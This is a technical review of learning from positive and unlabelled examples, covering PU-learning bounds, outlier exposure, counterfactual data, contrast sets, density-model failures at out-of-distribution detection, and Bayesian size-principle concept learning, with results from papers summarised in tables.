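*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) recommends choosing the class prior that makes the two classes as different as possible, so that the problem has a unique answer. Even when irreducibility holds, the estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes.

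### Covering the fewest unlabelled points

None of this matters if the learner knows a collection of concepts that includes the exactly right one. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses a rule for this case. Among the concepts that contain every labelled positive, the learner picks the one that contains the fewest points from the unlabelled pool. Bing Liu and colleagues first proved in 2002 that this rule, which doesn't use the class prior, works for every collection with finite VC dimension.

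The proof compares the chosen concept with the true one. Let M be the share of all inputs that the chosen concept misses, and W the share that it wrongly includes. Then

share covered by the chosen concept = share covered by the true concept + W − M

The true concept also contains all the labelled positives, so the learner could have picked it. The chosen concept therefore covers no more of the pool than the true one, so W is at most M, apart from sampling error. The labelled positives keep M small, because a concept that missed many positives would probably have missed at least one labelled example. The total error, W + M, is then at most about 2M.

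The rule solves the earlier circle problem, in which the concept has 999 members and the one excluded point, p, makes up half of all inputs. A pool of 100 inputs contains about 50 copies of p, but the positives contain none. The half-plane that covers the fewest pool points must therefore leave out p. It may also leave out members between p and the nearest labelled positive on either side, but with 100 positives there are typically only about 20 of these, or 1% of inputs.

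This rule needs numbers of positives and unlabelled inputs that both grow roughly as the VC dimension divided by the allowed error. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can succeed with far fewer positives. The labelled positives don't have to be a random sample of all positives. If labelling makes some kinds of positive up to ten times rarer among the labelled examples than among all positives, about ten times as many examples are enough.

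### When no concept fits

Often no rule in the learner's collection fits the real concept exactly, and then the unknown prior matters again. Mansouri and Ben-David show this with a single input x on which two available concepts disagree. In one world x is positive 10% of the time, and in another it is positive 90% of the time. In both worlds the labelled positives and the unlabelled pool contain only copies of x, so the learner has to give the same answer in both. Whichever answer it gives, it errs 90% of the time in one of the worlds, where the better concept would err only 10% of the time.

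In general, the best error that a learner can guarantee without knowing the prior a is

max(a, 1 − a) / min(a, 1 − a)

times the error of the best available concept, apart from sampling error. At a = 0.5 the factor is 1, so nothing is lost. At a = 0.1 it is 9, so if the best concept errs on 2% of inputs, the guarantee is only 18%.

A learner can achieve this bound by minimising

share of the pool covered + γ × share of labelled positives missed

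with γ = 1. If it knows a, it can set γ to 2a and come as close as it likes to the best concept. An approximate value helps too. If the learner's value of a is 20% too high, the factor is at most 1.4, and if it is 20% too low, the factor is at most 1.67. Underestimating a therefore weakens the guarantee more, which is the same asymmetry that Kiryo and colleagues saw in their networks, although they explained it by overfitting.

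### Negatives in the validation set

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared seventeen PU methods on two image collections and two smaller datasets. They also found that many published methods had used labelled negatives. Researchers had trained their networks on positives and unlabelled examples, but had chosen the settings or decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set of labelled positives and negatives, which is impossible for someone who has no negatives.

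Such a person can still compute a substitute. The accuracy of a classifier equals

2a × (share of positives it accepts) + (share of the pool it rejects) − a

so held-back positives, a held-back part of the pool and a value for the prior are enough. Another criterion, which needs no prior, measures how often a labelled positive gets a higher score than an unlabelled example.

Wang and colleagues also found that many researchers took the labelled positives out of the pool, which left too few positives in it. If half of all inputs are positive and half of those have labels, only a third of the remaining pool is positive. The loss estimates above assume that the pool represents all inputs, so methods based on them got worse as the number of labelled positives grew. Putting copies of the labelled positives back into the pool corrects this.

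The table gives accuracies on one version of CIFAR-10, in which five of the ten classes or so count as positive.

| Method | Settings chosen without negatives | Settings chosen with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Unbiased estimate, pool refilled | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| Non-negative estimate | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Non-negative estimate, pool refilled | 85.5% | 86.4% |
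| Dist-PU (2022), pool refilled | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Holistic-PU (2023) | 50.2% | 81.8% |

Without true labels to guide the choice of settings, Holistic-PU goes from looking competitive to doing no better than guessing, while most methods lose far less performance. Refilling the pool brings the two older estimates within two points of the best method. When Wang and colleagues divided the same ten classes differently, Dist-PU with a refilled pool fell to 72.6%, while another method reached 79.1%. No method did best on every dataset and measure, so a single published comparison is weak evidence of which one will work best on a new problem.

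### Questions that may get no answer

Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study a learner that chooses which inputs from the pool to ask about. If the input is positive, the learner gets the answer "positive" with probability ω. In all other cases it gets no answer. An online shop is in this position when it recommends a product, because a customer who doesn't click may dislike the product or may not have noticed it.

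An unanswered query rules out no concept, since a positive input can also go unanswered. Suppose first that the learner knows the class prior. It discards every concept that covers noticeably more of the pool than the prior allows, then asks only about inputs on which the remaining concepts disagree. Each answer of "positive" eliminates the concepts that exclude that input. The limit on size makes up for the missing negatives because, as in the counting argument above, a concept no larger than the true one can wrongly include only about as much as it misses.

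If the prior is unknown, the learner starts with a high upper limit on it and tracks how often it gets answers from the disputed region. Too few answers suggest that most of the region is negative and the limit is too high, so the learner lowers the limit and tries again.

A learner that chooses its questions can need far fewer of them. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the part of the bound that depends on ε. With randomly chosen inputs, the number of questions would grow about a hundredfold.

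The bound is larger than the one for ordinary active learning by a factor of θ/ω, plus a term for estimating ω. θ measures how much of the input space a group of nearly identical concepts can disagree about. The division by ω is unavoidable because unanswered questions are wasted, but Mansouri and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of θ is also unavoidable.

These results assume that one of the available concepts is exactly right and that the same input never appears twice. Without the second assumption, a single common input could make the learner fail, because if it asked about that input once and got no answer, it might have no way to learn anything more about it.

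### Where the pool ends

A perfect PU learner recovers p(+ | x), the same label probability that ordinary training aims for, and only for inputs that the pool could contain. Lee and colleagues make this limit precise for a pool that differs from the inputs the classifier will meet in use. Their guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension requires constants σ and q, with σ between 0 and 1 and q at least 1, such that every set of inputs S satisfies

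probability of S in use ≤ (1/σ) × (probability of S in the pool)^(1/q)

A pool of half relevant inputs and half junk is fine, with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. But if S never occurs in the pool, the right-hand side is zero, so the guarantee holds only if S never occurs in use either. Even in this setting, some concepts are much harder to learn efficiently than others. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies pools that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. It measures the difficulty by how many moments (averages of products of features) one must compare to distinguish the positives from the pool.

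Rare inputs may be missing from the pool even if it could have contained them. If one protein in a million is of a certain kind, a random sample of 4,906 proteins has a 99.5% chance of containing none of that kind. Likewise, a pool of ordinary lunches would probably contain no burrito with botulinum toxin, so two concepts that differ only in whether they include such burritos would cover the same lunches in the pool.

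The grapefruit classifier has the same problem. If the pool comes from a stall that sells only oranges and grapefruit, the rules "300 to 500 grams" and "300 grams upwards" cover the same unlabelled fruit. Weighing more oranges and grapefruit would not settle how to classify the 5-kilogram object, and neither would asking about fruit from the stall. Adding a few unlabelled watermelons to the pool would favour the narrower rule.

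## What extra negative examples and density models add

If someone labelled a few watermelons as neither oranges nor grapefruit, a classifier could use them as negatives in a region where it had no data. But nobody can collect an example of everything that isn't a grapefruit.

### Photographs of anything else

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested whether a broad sample of other things is enough. They took a trained classifier and trained it a little longer on its usual images together with outliers, which were images from none of its K classes. For an outlier, the right answer was an equal probability for every class:

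loss = average of −log p(correct label | x) over training images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x) over outliers

The number λ sets how much the outliers count, and was 0.5 for images.

This loss depends on something that ordinary training ignores. Let m(x) be the density of the training inputs, q(x) the density of the outliers and p*(k | x) the true label probability. The output that minimises the loss is

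p(k | x) = [m(x) p*(k | x) + λ q(x)/K] / [m(x) + λ q(x)]

The density of training inputs, m, cancels in ordinary training but not here. The output stays near p* where training inputs are much denser than outliers, and falls to 1/K where outliers are much denser.

In the bell-curve example, suppose the outliers have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, like the strays, and λ is 1/99. The best output at x = 1 is still 0.88, but at x = 10 it drops from 0.999999998 to 0.5. A million outliers would probably include none beyond x = 60, so past that point the output again depends on how the network extrapolates.

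For networks trained on small photographs and house numbers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web. The table gives the share of ordinary test images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Each figure is an average over several sets of unfamiliar images that the network had not trained on.

| Trained on | Standard network | With outlier exposure |
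|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. The house-number network's training outliers were all natural photographs, yet its false alarm rate on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

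Despite the better averages, there was little or no improvement in some tests. The CIFAR-100 network's false-alarm rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10 images, which show similar objects from different classes. The Places365 network's rate rose from 87.3% to 87.5% on 69 kinds of scene that it had not learned.

Variety mattered more than quantity. The networks often saw only about 1% of the 80 million images, and cutting the number to 50,000 made almost no difference. CIFAR-10's ten classes, however, hardly helped as outliers for CIFAR-100. Outliers can also be too easy to distinguish from the training data. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the outlier sentences more like the training text, because otherwise the network could tell them apart by a superficial cue and learn little else.

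### Noise as a negative

Hein and colleagues tried the same idea without collecting any photographs. Half of each training batch was noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. In a second version, they trained on adversarial noise, which they found by searching near each noise image for one that raised the network's confidence. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence in their top class. The ideal for unfamiliar images is 0.1.

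| Test images | Standard training | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Ordinary noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Training on plain noise fixed the network's response to plain noise but almost none of its responses to very similar inputs. A network trained on adversarial noise held up against a search five times as long as the one used in training, and its error rate on ordinary images did not rise. But neither kind of training made the network less confident about CIFAR-100 images or pictures of classrooms. A network can probably recognise noise by its texture alone, so it can learn to reject noise without using any of the features that distinguish a truck from a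 pickup truck.

The second version also made the network harder to fool by scaling. After Hein and colleagues moved the pixel values back into the valid range, 3.4% of the images in the scaling test still got more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% under standard training.

Hendrycks and colleagues had less success with noise. When they added noise to training images and used the noisy images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and did not detect new outliers. With a generator trained to produce images near the decision boundary, the detection score for CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90, but false alarms also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Further training on real outliers cut false alarms to 11.8%.

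### What the outliers cost

Training a network with extra negative examples can make it reject too much. In their critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from ImageNet. The network got better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% on unusual pictures of the ten familiar classes, such as corrupted images and photographs from other collections.

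Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary images. Their network's error rate dropped from 5.16% to 4.26% when they used outliers throughout training. The choice of outliers may explain part of the difference. Some of Li and colleagues' test photographs of familiar classes also came from ImageNet, so their network could have learned to treat resemblance to ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain the losses on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

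An extra class for outliers has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often left out hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Near misses

Outliers show what lies far from a class but reveal little about which features make something a member. The most informative negatives for identifying those features differ from a positive example in only one respect.

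For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to rewrite film reviews. Each worker had to turn a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

The earlier example with a strong feature of 3y and a weak feature of y shows why this helps. Suppose that the weak feature is the one people care about, and that an editor flips it together with the label while leaving the strong one alone. The two original examples become four:

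| Strong feature | Weak feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | +1 |

Starting from zero, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the sum of feature times label. This sum is 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0 for the strong feature and 4 for the weak one. The strong feature no longer predicts the label, so it cannot keep the weak one from being learned.

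The measured effect was large. The network in the table below is a small recurrent one, which reads a review word by word.

| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained only on original reviews or only on rewritten ones did badly on the other kind, so rewritten reviews have misleading patterns of their own. Combining the two sets removes many of these patterns from both. For instance, film genre stopped predicting whether a review was positive. BERT, a larger pretrained network, lost much less accuracy on rewritten reviews even without the combined data. Kaushik and colleagues found the same effect in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A network that saw only the second sentence got 69% right on the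 original data, but did little better than guessing when trained on the combined data.

However, the method treats everything the editors leave alone as irrelevant. When two workers rewrote the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 26%, so each probably left many relevant words in place. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes. They had a language model write variants that resembled the original review but changed more of it. In some settings, training on these variants improved a classifier more than training on the human edits.

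Near misses are also useful as tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually to change the right answer. They call the variants of one example a contrast set and count a model as consistent only if it gets the original and every variant right. The scores below are percentages, on a different measure for each dataset.

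| Dataset | Original test | Altered examples | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the altered ones, so the altered examples were not simply harder. In the sentence-structure test, the model had to decide which word a phrase describes. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, while in "demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The model almost never switched its answer when the phrase changed, so it used the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase.

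These models date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current language models, but the limitation that Gardner and colleagues point out still applies. Nobody can label every input near an example, so passing a contrast set proves little about the model's boundary there, although failing one proves that the boundary is wrong.

### Asking where the rules disagree

So far a person has had to think of the useful negative example. A learner that keeps track of its version space can find one itself by looking for an input on which the remaining rules disagree and asking for its label. If every answer eliminates half of the rules, q questions leave |H|/2^q of them, so about log₂|H| questions leave one. A million rules would take 20 questions. The four rules in the number puzzle take two, the first about 9 and the second about 21 or 7.

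A learner can also ask about cases where no data exist. Suppose it knows that grapefruit weights form a range that includes 500 grams but not 5,000. It can ask whether 2,750 grams is in the range, then keep halving the interval that contains the upper limit. Thirteen questions are enough to find that limit to within a gram, if someone can answer them.

This speed depends on finding questions that split the rules evenly, and sometimes there are none. Suppose H contains one rule h and, for each of a million possible inputs, another rule that agrees with h everywhere except on that input. If h is correct, each question eliminates only one of the other rules, so confirming h takes a million questions instead of 20.

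Collections like this are hard to avoid when the rules can be arbitrary computer programs, because any program has variants that make a single exception. For example, only a question about the excluded arrangement would distinguish "burritos, except for this one arrangement of atoms" from "burritos". A learner could dismiss such variants because they take longer to describe, but it would then be relying on an inductive bias rather than on the answers to its questions.

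H also has to contain the right concept. Suppose a medical system has four candidate goals: more cancer, less cancer, more years of healthy life, and fewer years of healthy life. It queries whether removing a tumour is good, and the answer "yes" rules out "more cancer" and "fewer years of healthy life". It then queries whether killing everyone is good, and the answer "no" rules out "less cancer", since killing everyone would also end cancer. The system would adopt the remaining goal, "more years of healthy life", even if its users also cared about things that weren't on the list.

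A learner that queries the user about inputs near its current boundary can still miss an ambiguity in what the labels mean. In the tank story, the tank photographs were the dark ones. A network that had learned "dark" might query the user about plain grey images of medium brightness. The user would label them all "no tank", and the network would learn that only very dark images count. A tank on a sunny day would be a useful query, but to choose it the learner must identify both "tank" and "dark" as plausible meanings of the labels. Alignment researchers call this identifying an inductive ambiguity. It requires a short list of natural candidate meanings, which is harder to produce than a list of inputs near the current boundary.

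### Density as a membership test

Another option, which needs no negative examples, is to model the density of the training inputs and reject any input whose density is too low. A good density model has to describe the whole input, so this method, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, ought to reject an image of a house number.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Glow needed 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about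 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house number had a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images, and Glow models trained on clothing, faces and ImageNet had similar failures. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour got the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per value. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers.

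Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by comparing the pixel values of the two collections. These have roughly the same mean, but those of house numbers vary less. A simple model shows why that matters. Let each of the 3,072 values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For images whose values have the same mean but variance v, the average log density per value is

−½ log(2π) − v/2

Images with v = 0.8 therefore have a log density 0.1 higher per value than the model's own samples, or 307 higher in total, which makes them about 10¹³³ times denser. In two of the three colour channels, house numbers have about 20% less variance than CIFAR-10. The density model in this example is exactly right, so better training would not remove the effect. Nalisnick and colleagues' derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow and uses a local approximation, but it correctly predicts that fading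 images towards grey raises their density.

One reply is to test for typicality, which means checking whether an input looks like a usual sample instead of whether its density is high. In the simple model, the average squared value of a sample is almost always between 0.9 and 1.1, so an image that scores 0.8 would fail the test. But Li and colleagues object that someone has to choose what to measure. The same image would pass if the test used the average value instead of the average squared value.

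They also argue that density answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from somewhere else are proportional to

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | training data)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs is as suspicious of −2 as of +2, and its detection score works out at 0.86. Simply treating larger numbers as more suspicious, which would be a terrible description of the familiar inputs, scores 0.92. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real networks. When they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting images of new classes.

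Outliers can supply an estimate of the numerator. Hendrycks and colleagues further trained PixelCNN++, another CIFAR-10 density model, to give outliers a lower density than CIFAR-10 images. The model's detection score for house numbers rose from 0.16, far worse than guessing, to 0.76. Even then, catching 95% of the house numbers meant wrongly flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 images.

These failures do not carry over directly to generative classifiers. A generative classifier compares the density of the same input under different classes, so any preference for smooth images that all the classes share cancels out.

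### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked what any method could achieve with only labelled examples of the known classes. They required that, given enough examples, the learner come close to the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

If unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones, a learner trained only on familiar data cannot always find the best rule for telling them apart. Suppose an input x makes up 10% of the familiar data, and half of all future inputs are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all be copies of x, or none of them might be. In the first case, a learner that accepts x errs on half of all inputs, while one that rejects x errs on only 5%. In the second case, a learner that rejects x errs on 5%, while the best rule accepts x and makes no errors. The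 training data are the same in both cases, so more of them would not help the learner choose.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The learner can then rely on memory, because it eventually sees nearly every familiar input that matters and can reject everything else. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 2^24,576 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so memorising them is impractical.

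Detection can be learned under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that this holds for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, which fits the experiments with emojis and house numbers. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that part of the pessimism comes from requiring a uniform guarantee, in which one number of examples is enough in every case. Several of the impossible problems become learnable under a weaker, non-uniform guarantee, which lets the number depend on the case, and the paper gives algorithms for them. The drawback, similar to that of Gold's learners, is that someone who doesn't know which case they are in may not know when they have enough examples.

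### Unfamiliar inputs and non-members

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that larger networks and more pretraining only partly solve the problem of accepting unfamiliar images. They tested 14 networks on ImageNet photographs and three sets of unfamiliar images. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. On the hardest set, which contained new classes of object, a standard ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56.2%.

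To test whether the networks' features contained the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both kinds, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, it fell more than five points short of a perfect detection score. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might do better than a linear classifier on the last layer, so this result sets no strict limit, although Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible. Existing detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, largely because they had no way to determine which features to use. The best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images were often poor for another.

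Some networks did much better on the new classes because their pretraining data included the larger collection those classes came from. Pretraining on that collection is an indirect form of outlier exposure and works for the same reason.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model that had been trained on text from many genres to classify whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentence pairs based on image captions, its confidence was so high that a detector would have accepted over 95% of them. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but the same three labels apply to the new pairs, so a detector need not reject those the model labels correctly. A new kind of input can still belong to a known class, as a waterbird on land does. They acknowledge this and advise developers to decide whether a system should handle such inputs or flag them.

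## Inductive biases that decide where labels do not

A person can easily recognize a waterbird on land, but its label doesn't follow from photographs of waterbirds on water. A trained network will classify it anyway, so something other than the labels must determine the network's answer. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that no learner can go beyond its examples without an inductive bias, and the counting argument from the number puzzle supports this.

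Mitchell listed several possible sources of a reasonable bias, including knowledge of the subject, the intended use of the concept, knowledge of how the examples were obtained, a preference for simple rules, and analogy with things learned earlier. These sources can imply different boundaries for the same class.

### Simple rules reach too far

Adding a limit to a rule makes the rule longer. "Odd numbers" is shorter than "odd numbers from 3 to 19", and it already gets every label right because the negatives in the number puzzle (4, 14 and 28) are all even. A second threshold at 600 grams would also make the grapefruit classifier more complicated without correcting any training examples. A learner that selects the simplest separating rule will therefore set no limit on a class on any side where there are no negatives.

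In the puzzle, there are 1,275 rules of the form "odd numbers from a to b" for numbers below 100. If a learner considers this whole family as likely as "all odd numbers" and splits that probability equally among its rules, each one starts out 1,275 times less likely than "all odd numbers". The labels don't change this preference, because both kinds of rule fit them.

Neural networks also prefer simple functions. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 in the training set came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to predict the label. The test pictures mixed the combinations and were labelled by vehicle, and networks given standard training did no better than guessing. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports the same pattern on other datasets: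 networks used only the simplest feature unless the training method forced them to differ from one another.

How much simplicity helps depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the preference for simple functions to ReLU activations and searches for replacements that suit each task better. The best ones it found for image classification were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. Activations that favoured more complex functions did better on tabular data, regression and problems with shortcuts.

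### The size principle

A learner can favour narrow rules without any negatives if it knows how someone picked the positives. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum developed this idea in his 1999 thesis, which Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, summarises. Suppose a concept has k members and someone draws n examples from it at random, with repeats allowed. Then

p(examples | concept) = (1/k)^n

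Tenenbaum called this the size principle. In one of his examples, a learner sees 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 upwards, so these four examples are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". If the concept were the even numbers, drawing only powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence.

The same formula applies to 3, 5, 13 and 19.

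| Rule | Members | Likelihood of the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers below 100 | 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The evidence for the second rule is about 950 times as strong as for the first, and the evidence for the third is 2.7 times as strong as for the second. The factor of 950 is almost enough to cancel the 1,275-to-1 handicap from the preference for simplicity. A fifth example between 3 and 19 would raise that factor to about 5,300 and reverse the order, because the evidence for a limit grows with every example while the handicap stays fixed.

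However, the list of four numbers beats the primes by 9.4 to 1, so a learner that judged rules by size alone would never generalise. Murphy makes the same point with "powers of two except 32", which explains 16, 8, 2 and 64 better than "powers of two" does. Only a prior, the probability each rule has before any examples, can exclude such rules. The next table gives the resulting probability that each of three other numbers belongs to the concept, if the four rules above are the only candidates.

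| Prior | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules equally likely | 13% | 3% | 0.004% |
| The list 100 times less likely than the others | 94% | 25% | 0.03% |

The choice of prior completely changes the answer for 7, but 21 is excluded either way. Here the size principle mostly determines how far the concept reaches, and the prior mostly determines which numbers inside that range belong. The right prior also depends on the subject. In Murphy's example, someone who knows that 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 follow an arithmetic rule will find 400 more plausible than 1183, but someone who thinks they are healthy cholesterol levels will find 1183 more plausible.

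Murphy also treats measurements, such as weights. Assume that the positives fall evenly over an interval of unknown position and length, and that an interval's prior probability is proportional to 1 divided by its length. If n examples span a range r, a new input at distance d beyond that range is a member with probability

1 / (1 + d/r)^(n−1)

For grapefruit that span 300 to 500 grams, r is 200, and the formula gives these probabilities:

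| Grapefruit seen | 550 grams | 600 grams | 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 13% | 2.6% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Three examples of grapefruit, with no oranges, are enough to make it very doubtful that the 5-kilogram object is a grapefruit. With the logistic classifier, adding oranges could never have that effect, no matter how many were used.

### When the examples are not a random sample

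Everything in those tables depends on what Tenenbaum called strong sampling, in which someone draws the examples from the concept. Under weak sampling, someone picks inputs without regard to the concept and then labels them. Every rule that fits the labels then explains them equally well, whatever its size. Suppose the candidates for 16, 8, 2 and 64 are the powers of two, the even numbers and all numbers up to 100. With equal priors and weak sampling, 88 belongs to the concept with probability 2/3 and 87 with probability 1/3. Murphy points out that further examples would never change this, even if they were all powers of two.

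The number puzzle involves weak sampling, since someone asked about seven numbers and got answers. So does the usual way of building a training set, in which engineers collect inputs and then label them. The label probability p(y | x) contains no factor for the size of a class, so discriminative training has no equivalent of the size principle. Generative training has one because p(x | y) must sum to one over x, so a model that spreads probability over a larger region must give less of it to the examples.

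In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor considers applying strong sampling to the burrito problem. The learner would search for a simple set of good burritos and treat the training burritos as uniform draws from it, but she objects that this assumes too much. The grapefruit formula makes the same assumption, so it can treat the rarity of heavy grapefruit as evidence that they don't exist. Suppose that grapefruit weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 400 grams and a standard deviation of 40. A sample of 100 will typically range from about 300 to 500 grams. The formula then gives a 550-gram object a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of being a grapefruit, although about one real grapefruit in 11,000 is at least that heavy.

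Taylor also objects that uniform sampling favours burritos with simple descriptions. The atoms of an ordinary warm burrito can be arranged in vastly more ways than those of a very regular one, such as a frozen crystal. Adding all the crystalline burritos to the set hardly increases its size, so the size principle does little to exclude them. Taylor suggests weighting burritos by complexity instead of sampling uniformly, which would fix this problem but still rely on the sampling assumption.

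### Three Dalmatians

People seem to make the sampling assumption when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, showed 22 students pictures of objects with invented names. After seeing one or three examples of a "fep", each student picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. The table gives the average share of matching pictures they chose. Its labels use the animal names, but the averages also cover vegetables and vehicles.

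| Examples of a fep | Other dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

Every dog-related meaning that fits the first Dalmatian also fits the second and third, so a learner that only eliminates meanings would give the same answers after one Dalmatian as after three. The size principle predicts the drop from 76% to 16%, because three Dalmatians would be a coincidence if "fep" meant "dog". In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the possible meanings come from a tree of categories built from the students' own ratings of how similar the objects were. That tree excludes almost every logically possible meaning, including "all dogs except Labradors".

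Other psychologists later proposed that three pictures shown side by side draw attention to what they have in common. When they showed the pictures one at a time, the effect reversed. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 variants with 50 people each to find out why. The effect was large when people saw the single examples first, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. It disappeared or reversed when people saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had seen three Dalmatians still had them in mind when they saw one.

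A more direct test varies who chooses the example. The theory predicts that people will generalise less when a teacher who knows the word picks the example, because only the teacher chooses from among the concept's members. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated an earlier version of this test five times. The combined results confirmed the prediction, but the effect was smaller than in the original. People are therefore sensitive to how examples are chosen, though perhaps less than an ideal learner would be.

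A preference for small concepts can also arise without any assumption about sampling. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) starts from the requirement that members of a good category resemble each other more than they resemble non-members. It shows that learners who want such categories tend to favour ones that cover less than half of all possible things.

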